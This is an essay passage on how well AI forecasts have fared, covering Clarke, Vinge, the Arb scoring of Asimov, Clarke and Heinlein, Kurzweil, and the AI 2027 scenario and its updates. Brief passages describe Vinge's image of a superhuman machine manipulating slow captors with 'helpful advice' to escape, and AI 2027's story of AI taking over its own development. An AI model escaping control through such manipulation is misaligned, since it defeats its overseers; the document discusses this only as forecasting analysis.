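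A story can count as a forecast if its writers say in advance that they intend its dates as predictions. AI 2027 met this condition, and its writers later graded their own predictions. Few novelists have offered to do the same.

### Clarke on why prophets fail

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, first published in 1962, is non-fiction. Clarke wanted to set out the limits of what technology could do, and wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when". He began with experts who had wrongly called something impossible, and sorted their mistakes into two kinds.

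A "failure of nerve" happens when someone has all the relevant facts and still cannot accept what follows from them. Clarke's main example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the 20th century that no practical machine could carry people long distances through the air. Engineers already had everything they needed to build one. Newcomb made this mistake even though he had written a science-fiction novel about antigravity.

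A "failure of imagination" happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for undiscovered ones. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, but scientists later found out by analysing starlight with a spectroscope. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to explain the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of using its energy. He died in 1937, five years before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction.

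Both kinds of mistake occur in forecasts about AI. Todd tends to place his benchmark forecasts halfway between a slow trend and a fast one, which looks like a mild failure of nerve. A forecaster who did not expect neural networks to succeed in 2005 might blame a failure of imagination. But mistakes are much easier to classify this way in hindsight. If the fast trend had stopped, Todd's caution would have looked like good judgment.

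Clarke also had no name for the opposite mistake, expecting too much, which Simon and Minsky both made. He made it himself with hovercraft, giving them a whole chapter that embarrassed him when he reread it almost forty years later.

### The first law

Clarke drew his first law from these cases. When a "distinguished but elderly" scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

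Newcomb and Rutherford fit the law, as does Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. Clarke, however, chose his examples because they had failed. Scientists who call perpetual motion impossible have been right for centuries, but nobody collects their statements. In 1960 Clarke himself, then 42 and with a degree in physics, wrote that no signal could ever travel faster than light. He nearly matched the kind of scientist his law describes, and so far he has been right.

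Young forecasters aren't immune to such mistakes either. In 1929 N. S. Norway, better known as the novelist Nevil Shute, was about 30 and made a forecast as an aeronautical engineer. He predicted that commercial aircraft would reach their limit, probably by 1980, at 110 to 130 miles an hour. By his death in 1960, aircraft had passed every limit he set by a factor of more than five.

Cold fusion counts against both halves of the law. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, who was distinguished and in his early sixties, announced that they had produced nuclear energy at about room temperature. Leading laboratories could not repeat the result, and most authorities dismissed it. Clarke thought in 1999 that the question was far from settled and that unlimited clean energy might be the most important event of the early 21st century. Cold fusion has not provided that energy, and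 the elderly scientists who rejected it still appear to be right.

The law is little help in judging forecasts of when something will happen. Simon was right that a computer could become world chess champion, but badly wrong about when. A claim that something is possible has no deadline, so it can hardly ever be proved wrong, even though it can eventually be proved right.

In disputes about AI's dangers, Clarke's law gives different answers depending on how people word the question. It implies that readers should doubt a scientist who calls something impossible, whether the claim is that AI cannot possibly wipe out humanity or that nobody could control a superintelligent machine. The law can therefore support both alarm and reassurance.

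### Clarke's dates for machine intelligence

Although Clarke said he did not care when things would happen, he ended the book with a chart of dates. On an aviation forum, a member called tinerj copied out some of them: artificial intelligence in 2000, robots in 2020, machines more intelligent than people in 2080 and a "world brain" in 2100. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* gives slightly different years, with AI beginning by the late 1990s, perhaps because Clarke revised the book several times.

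The entry for 2000 in Clarke's chart is too vague to score. Researchers had called their field artificial intelligence since the 1950s, but if Clarke meant a machine as capable as a person, he was wrong. His prediction for 2080 is clearer, and that date is still more than fifty years away. It now looks cautious, since LEAP's median expert expects AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century. Clarke was much too optimistic on other subjects, predicting fusion power for 1990.

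Clarke later moved his date forward by decades. His timeline of the 21st century, which Kurzweil reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, has AI reaching human levels in 2020. It also has the world destroying all its nuclear weapons in 2009 and Prince Harry flying in space in 2013, so Clarke was at least partly playing. If he meant the 2020 date as a forecast, it was wrong. In 1964 he told the BBC, without giving a date, that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines (Fortune, 2024), and his reputation as a prophet of AI rests more safely on that statement.

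### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge was much more specific. In his 1993 essay he argued that technology was about to produce something more intelligent than people, in roughly these steps:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will soon match the power of the human brain.
2. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.
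3. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the new machine can design a still better one, and do it faster.
4. Progress then runs away so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Vinge called this point the Singularity.

The third step came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had published it in 1965. Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not appear before 2000, a prediction that has held up much less well than his argument.

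Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build it into a computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He took this variety as a reason for confidence. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) again called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments that superhuman intelligence would arrive.

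Having several routes raises the chance of success only if one can succeed when another fails. If each of Vinge's four routes has a 20% chance of success and all are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But Vinge acknowledged that three of the four depended largely on better hardware. If those three either all succeed or all fail, the chance drops to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

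The date also depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap would close in about 15 years, around 2007, and the larger one in about 50, around 2042. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in 10 to 40 years, and Vinge's dates were close to theirs.

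In the summary at the top of his essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which meant by 2023. Further down, he noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and he gave a more exact forecast: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The thirty-year claim failed. The entry *Vernor Vinge* on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, marks it as closed and incorrect. Almost nothing could refute the defence that Vinge promised only the means and that the computers of 2023 may prove to have been powerful enough, so that defence deserves little credit. His range, however, stays open until the end of 2030, and he stood by it in 2010.

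The range is the better statement to score, because Vinge wrote it to remove an ambiguity and it admits some doubt. It is still fairly close to his summary, since it also implies that the event would probably happen by the end of 2023. Suppose "surprised" means a 10% chance, split equally between too early and too late, and the other 90% is spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. The chance of the event by the end of 2023 is then 5% + 90% × 19/26, or about 71%. Because the event did not happen, a 71% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.50, while a forecast of certainty gets 1, the worst possible score. Most people quote Vinge's summary, which presents a probable event as certain.

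By 2010 Vinge was describing the event as the arrival of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems have since proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, but mathematics is only one of those dimensions. Judging by the panel's dates for AGI, LEAP's median expert would presumably be surprised if Vinge proved right. However, METR found that AI's help explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which is what one would expect from Vinge's third step.

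Vinge also described what would count as evidence against his forecast, which few forecasters do. If the Singularity were not coming, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would no longer be able to manage the complexity of their chips. Computers kept improving, though that does not prove him right.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Vinge and Clarke are only two writers, and people remember them partly for what they got right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes an attempt to avoid this problem. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for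 being right.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff used software and manual searches to find predictions, then graded each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

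| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less striking, and some of Heinlein's, such as that there would be no time travel, were almost impossible to get wrong.

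A hit rate of about 45% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often an ordinary well-informed person would have been right about the same things. The writers gave no probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. Counting ambiguous cases as misses lowers Asimov's rate from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Many of Clarke's predictions were about the details of rockets, so his rate is only indirect evidence of how well he judged AI. Asimov made one relevant forecast, in a 1964 *New York Times* article, that robots would be "neither common nor very good" in 2014, which was a fair description of most household robots that year.

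Some of the grades were doubtful too. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, and Arb marked this correct because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous". He also accepted that most of the predictions were far vaguer than questions in modern forecasting contests.

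Another reader, Chris-Lons, doubted that Karnofsky had avoided the selection problem. Writers may become classics partly because their guesses aged well, while readers forget those whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous. This objection is probably partly right, since a writer's stories and essays draw on the same ideas. But Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all famous by the 1960s, before anyone could check most of their long-range predictions, and Heinlein is still grouped with the other two even though his predictions did poorly.

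Karnofsky had a reason to want a favourable result, because he was defending his own argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. Even so, he called the three writers mediocre as a group but not clueless, and thought that careful modern forecasts of AI should do better than their casual ones.

Clarke claimed even less for science fiction, guessing that no more than 1% of its readers would make reliable prophets, but that nearly all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of it. If he was right, a love of science fiction is almost no evidence that someone can forecast, though a lack of interest in it might be a reason to doubt their forecasts.

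### Scenarios, words and military advice

Fiction can be useful without being accurate about dates. A story about a new machine has to show people living with it, so its author must think about effects that an engineer might leave out. Clarke also considered such effects in his non-fiction. In his BBC appearance he predicted that better communications would end commuting, and Fortune credits him with foreseeing remote work. He went too far when he said that the city would stop making sense as a meeting place.

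Some of the most useful scenarios are very short. To show why a superhuman machine would be hard to confine, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would be more than a century for the prisoner, who could use the time to devise "helpful advice" that led to escape. Readers can judge the argument without knowing when such a machine will exist.

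Science-fiction writers have also supplied terms for discussing AI. "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and Vinge did more than anyone to popularise "singularity" in its modern sense. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he paired "what if" questions with stories that explored them, and distinguished soft takeoffs, in which the transition takes years, from hard takeoffs, which are sudden. People who disagree about AI's future still use both takeoff terms.

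Governments have asked novelists for this kind of help. Clarke testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives about space in 1975. In 2019 France's defence innovation agency announced a more organised effort, a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers who would imagine threats the armed forces might overlook. The writers worked with illustrators, academics and officers on scenarios set between 2030 and 2060. One published scenario was about a nation of pirates. In another, people retreated into separate digital versions of reality, so that citizens of the same country no longer agreed about what was around them. The ministry kept some scenarios secret.

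Such an exercise is worthwhile if an officer reads the story and notices that nobody has planned for the kind of attack it describes, even if no pirate nation appears by 2060. But this makes it hard for the exercise to fail, and secrecy makes its value even harder for outsiders to judge. A fair test would compare the plans of officers who had read the scenarios with those of officers who had not, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

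### Learning from things that never happened

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known warning against using stories in this way. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that discussions of AI kept starting from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. A historian can learn from a past war because it happened, but a film's writers chose every event in it. People remember vivid scenes much as they remember real cases, and even someone who rejects a film's story may start from it and adjust too little.

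Yudkowsky's other objection is that a storyteller usually has to choose one ending, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%. A novel also contains many details, and each one makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%.

This is a strong argument against using a story as evidence that something is likely, but a much weaker one against using a story to notice a possibility, which was the Red Team's purpose. In practice, people go from noticing a possibility to thinking it likely. An officer who has just read about pirates, for example, may start to think that pirates are probable.

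Writers also explore a biased selection of possibilities. Avin's reasons for this include the need to entertain and the pressure to give AI a body. Conflict holds an audience's attention, and actors can fight a robot more easily than software on a distant server. Asimov gave his robots rules against harming people, but a robot that follows its rules without difficulty makes little plot, so his stories are mostly about the rules going wrong.

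The demands of a story can pull a writer far from his own forecasts, as Arthur C. Clarke's work shows. In *Profiles of the Future* he called the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile too absurd to be worth refuting, and wrote that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. A few years later he helped to create HAL, the computer that kills most of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anyone who took Clarke's view of AI from the film would have believed nearly the opposite of what he had argued in print. His non-fiction may have been too trusting, though, since a machine could do great harm without hostility by pursuing the wrong goal.

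Stories can also influence the future they describe. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction offers useful metaphors but no valid foresight, and that it has inspired several generations of engineers while narrowing their ideas of what to build. If an engineer reads about a talking computer as a child and builds one as an adult, the novelist will seem to have predicted it, but deserves credit for influence rather than forecasting.

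## How well have professional futurists done?

Professional futurists, unlike novelists, claim that the events they describe will happen. They sell those claims through books, lectures and advice to companies, and need no qualification to do so. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, where executives paid $15,000 for nine days of training in fast-advancing technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He says he took up forecasting because technology businesses often build what they intended but launch it at the wrong time.

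Many futurists assume that a current trend will continue. In 1998 the business writer Patrick Dixon noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. Some futurists write scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how events might unfold. Companies often prepare several and test their plans against each, without saying which is most likely. Other futurists apply one large idea to every subject. Alvin Toffler's idea was that change was accelerating, and in 1970 he predicted that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000.

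### Scoring the famous names

In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer, tested how well futurists' methods work. He chose from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that his own opinions would not affect the selection, and looked for predictions old enough to check. He graded the predictions strictly as written, counting near misses as misses, and left out statements that something "may" happen because nothing could refute them.

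None of the futurists did well. Several had made too few clear predictions for Luu to calculate an accuracy rate, and the few he could check from Buckminster Fuller, Gerard O'Neill and Jacque Fresco were all wrong. He added people from outside the list whom he remembered as accurate so that he would have some successes to study.

| Forecaster | Known as | Share correct | Relied mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
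| Michio Kaku | Physicist and broadcaster | 3% | Interviews with over 150 scientists, faith in "quantum" technology |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | 7% (4 of 59) | Accelerating growth |
| Patrick Dixon | Business futurist | 10% | Extending trends |
| Steve Yegge | Programmer | 50% (4.5 of 9) | Knowledge of his own industry |
| Bryan Caplan | Economist | 100% (23 of 23 bets) | Betting against unlikely claims |

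Luu blames the futurists' failures mostly on shallow knowledge. Dixon was roughly right about the price of phone lines but did not work out why a household would want so many lines, even though he expected mobile phones to spread. Kaku thought that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 and that fibre optics would survive because they depended on quantum effects. The futurists also tended to treat computers as a cure for every problem, and to advertise their successes instead of studying their mistakes. Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, then changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

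The more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and criticised themselves. Yegge, for example, thought Luu had marked him too generously. Luu was also impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software. The memos gave too few dates to be scored. Insiders could still be wrong, as when Microsoft's Steve Ballmer later said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

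The comparison favours Yegge and Caplan in some ways. Yegge made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own field, while Kurzweil tried to describe whole societies decades ahead. Caplan waited for other people to say something rash and then bet against them, which can win bets but is a poor way to learn what new technology is coming. He was also lucky at least once, when Britain left the European Union a month after the deadline of his bet that no large country would leave before 2020. Luu acknowledges that picking accurate people from memory could bias the results. His strongest evidence is therefore about the futurists, whom he did not pick himself.

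### Kurzweil's argument from hardware

Kurzweil set out his best-known forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), one of five case studies that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, chose for close analysis. His argument for human-level AI runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of calculations per second that a dollar can buy has grown exponentially for about a century.
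2. Each type of hardware eventually stops improving, but a new type then takes over, so the overall growth continues.
3. Better computers help engineers to design still better ones, so the growth accelerates. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns.
4. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. In total that is 10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.
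5. On this trend, a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019, would match the brain in 2019.
6. Software takes about another decade, partly because researchers have to learn from the brain how to write it, so machines reach human level in 2029.

Kurzweil's fifth step was wrong. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his figure with the speed of an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000. The computer performed about 11 trillion calculations a second, which is about 1,800 times slower than his figure. Graphics chips, which AI developers use to train neural networks, would have narrowed the gap a good deal but not closed it.

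Luu thinks anyone who had spoken to a chip engineer could have seen the problem coming. By the time Kurzweil was writing about ever faster growth, university courses were already teaching that the usual ways of speeding up processors would soon become less effective. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve but not at what was producing it. He also rounded in his own favour. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual increase would exceed a year. Luu found that the increase in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

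### Who grades the predictions

Kurzweil judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Together these make up 86% of the total.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied the MIRI dataset, asked volunteers to check. For 2009 he divided Kurzweil's text into 172 predictions, and eight assessors supplied 506 ratings, about three for each prediction. They found roughly as many right as wrong. For 2019 he used 105 predictions and received answers from 34 of the 46 people who had volunteered, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027. Between them they made 3,078 ratings, which Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarises:

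- 12% true
- 12% weakly true
- 10% undecided
- 15% weakly false
- 52% false

All the assessors agreed that five of Kurzweil's predictions were false. These were mostly about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller seemed to be in the room. The prediction they rated most accurate was that society would still have an underclass. The next most accurate, and more impressive for 1999, was that people would use almost unbreakable encryption, yet databases would record practically every move they made.

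Part of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' verdict on his predictions for 2009 comes from how people interpret them. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the 2009 results, points out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. They may also have disagreed about whether "X is Y" means that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. For example, when Kurzweil writes that computers are embedded in furniture and clothing, a generous reader would call him right if a few such products existed.

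Luu's 7% comes from another set of predictions, a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of the 86%. Luu also objects to how Armstrong added up the ratings for 2019. If each prediction's ratings are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 come out as "true". But averaging also cuts the share that come out as "false" from 52% to 30%, because it pulls disputed predictions toward the middle. Kurzweil did poorly for 2019 on all of these counts except his own. Armstrong still suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done much worse, but nobody had collected their predictions to compare.

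### Wrong about products, closer on the trend

A forecaster can be wrong about nearly every product and still have a fair idea of where technology is heading. Kurzweil's prediction of three-dimensional phone calls depended on good displays, fast connections, a low price and people willing to wear the equipment, and the lack of any one of these was enough to make it fail. But a broad trend such as cheaper computing can continue even if most of the products that use it fail.

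Exponential growth also makes large errors in quantity look smaller when expressed in years. A computer that is 1,800 times too slow is about 11 doublings behind. Kurzweil's machine would arrive about 11 years late if speed per dollar doubles every year, and about 16 years late if it doubles every 18 months. Such a delay would be a disaster for a business that had planned to sell the machine in 2019, but it is a modest error in a forecast covering a century.

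It is less clear what Kurzweil's record implies for his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. If his predictions tend to come true ten years late, it would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he said, the thirty years he predicted in 1999 would become sixty, and it would arrive in 2059. Readers suggested both rules after seeing Armstrong's results, but there is little evidence for either.

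Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date, which was close to the median for futurists in the MIRI dataset. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The date no longer looks eccentric. In November 2026 the AI 2027 team put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. LEAP's median expert still thinks 2029 is much too early, with forecasts that imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

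If Kurzweil turns out to be right, it will be only partly for the reasons he gave. He correctly said that computing power would be decisive when many AI researchers doubted it. But he expected an ordinary person's computer to match the brain, whereas today's AI came from companies that made up for slower hardware by buying far more of it. Matching his figure for the brain in 2019 would have taken at least $18 million worth of those Apple computers, which a large company could easily afford. His forecast depended on the price of computing, and he did not foresee how much investors would be willing to spend.

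### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combined trends, expert advice and storytelling. None of its five writers was a professor. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting contest run by the research organisation RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group after doing safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more enjoyable.

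Kokotajlo already had a track record from a scenario he published in August 2021, covering the years to 2026. In it he predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI systems that reason in writing before they answer. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the 2021 scenario could pass for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Alexander was promoting a colleague's work, but the predictions were specific, and Kokotajlo made them over a year before ChatGPT was released.

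The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time, asking what would probably follow from the period before, then threw away the first version and repeated the process. They extended trends in computing and AI performance, ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development, and the story ends either in catastrophe or with people slowing down in time to avoid it.

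The year in the title, 2027, was the team's mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. The team's medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% in some later year or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

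### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the parts about 2025. That August, they and their colleague Brendan Halstead covered early 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents for consumers appear in mid-2025 but few people use them | Largely correct |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
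| The leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| AI takes over much of programming in early 2026 | "Very on-point", in the team's view |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
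| The leader can keep out criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Not achieved |

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) supports the first verdict. It reports that shopping and browsing agents from OpenAI and others had disappointed, while coding agents had improved enormously. The team also gave themselves credit for describing how companies train a chatbot to follow written rules, but admitted that companies were already doing this when they published.

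Overall, the August review put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, compared with 65% in February. At 65%, something the scenario places ten months away takes about 15 months, and at 90% it takes about 11. But the two figures cover different predictions, because the August calculation dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench that had gone badly.

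Kokotajlo uses these speeds to forecast. If events are moving at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, he can push back its remaining dates to match. This works only if events keep following the scenario's path. The scenario did better on technology and revenue than on Chinese politics and company security. Its last chapters depend on what governments and AI systems choose to do, so a good score for 2025 is weak evidence that those chapters will be accurate.

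### Five years of changing dates

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median dates for AGI, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects them. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

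| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication of AI 2027) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its predicted date for the end of the world. Some compared the old mode of 2027 with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Ten months later the forecast dates became much earlier. After METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

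The team moved their dates both later and earlier, as good forecasters should. But within twelve months, Lifland's median moved four years later and then a year and a half earlier. Someone deciding whether to train for a new career should treat any one of these dates as an estimate that may soon change.

### Disputes about the models

The blogger titotal examined the scenario's mathematical models in 2025. In one version, each doubling of the length of task that AI could complete took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite in about four years, whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. The assumed 10% did more to determine the forecast date than any measurement of what AI could do, although some acceleration of this kind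 is plausible, because an AI that could do everything would have no limit on task length.

He also found that a graph the team had circulated did not match their own model, and the team accepted this. By early 2026, the length of programming tasks had grown at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace expected from the faulty graph.

By August 2026 the team preferred a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending in spring 2028. If programmers are now only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure,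 it takes 44 months, ending in spring 2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* draws partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

This model then underestimated the pace of progress. The team calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

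Ramez Naam, a technologist who has also written science-fiction novels, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from other companies. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. In the scenario's original chart, AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, which Naam considers an overestimate of more than a hundredfold. The chart used METR's test tasks, and the team had warned that real work might be harder, but they expected at most about a tenfold gap. Naam also cites economists who attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to higher spending.

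METR and Naam could both be right. A company can do research faster by giving agents thousands of short tasks and having people check the results. But to replace the researchers, as they eventually do in AI 2027, the agents would have to manage long projects alone. Naam's figures are more relevant to whether they can do that, while METR's are better evidence of how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

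### Methods that went with accuracy

Forecasters' job titles explain little of this record. Kaku is a physicist who interviewed more than 150 scientists, but he had the lowest score in Luu's table. The AI 2027 team included a student and a blogger, but Todd ranks their scenario among the most accurate forecasts of its period.

Short deadlines and public grading seem to help. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half. The grades are self-assigned, like Kurzweil's, but a forecaster who admits to being wrong a third of the time is easier to believe than one who claims to be right 86% of the time. Predicting one year ahead is much easier than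 predicting twenty, so the figures do not show that the report's forecasters are more skilled than Kurzweil.

Extending a trend worked best for people who knew what was driving it. Chip engineers around 2000 could see the same curve as Kurzweil and also knew why it would bend. Forecasters who relied on one idea did badly in Luu's review, as they had in Tetlock's study of political experts. Scenarios are not much use for forecasting unless they include dates and numbers that somebody later checks.

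Putting probabilities on a forecast does not fix a weak method. Luu makes this point about an elaborate model that Karnofsky used to estimate when AI would transform the world. The model's probability that this will happen ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu says that nobody with deep knowledge of chips chose the figure for future prices. Kurzweil's forecast and the version of the AI 2027 model with the 10% assumption had the same weakness. Before trusting a model's date, a reader can check which number affects it most and where the forecaster got that number.

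## What can philosophers and self-taught theorists add to forecasts about AI?

Philosophers who write about AI seldom predict dates. They usually argue that something is possible or impossible, or that one thing would follow from another. The share of claims that have come true is a poor measure of such work, because many of the claims have no deadline and others depend on conditions that nobody has met yet. A fairer test is to identify what an argument rules out and check whether it happens.

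Some arguments about the limits of AI rule out very little. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that machines could never match minds. Any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules cannot prove, but he thought people could see that it is true. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this puts no limit on what a machine can do. They could extract only a much weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can be best at every conceivable task, but a machine could still beat every person at every task that people care about.

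### Dreyfus against the programmers

Hubert Dreyfus, a young philosopher, spent three months at RAND in the summer of 1964 studying the prospects for thinking machines. He had no background in AI, so by Ballantyne's standard he was trespassing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

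Dreyfus described the same sequence of early success, confident promises and a long stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He criticized Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967, because a program that Simon had helped write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He also looked into a computer's geometry proof. A leading authority had praised it, saying the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years, but historians credit it to Pappus, around AD 300.

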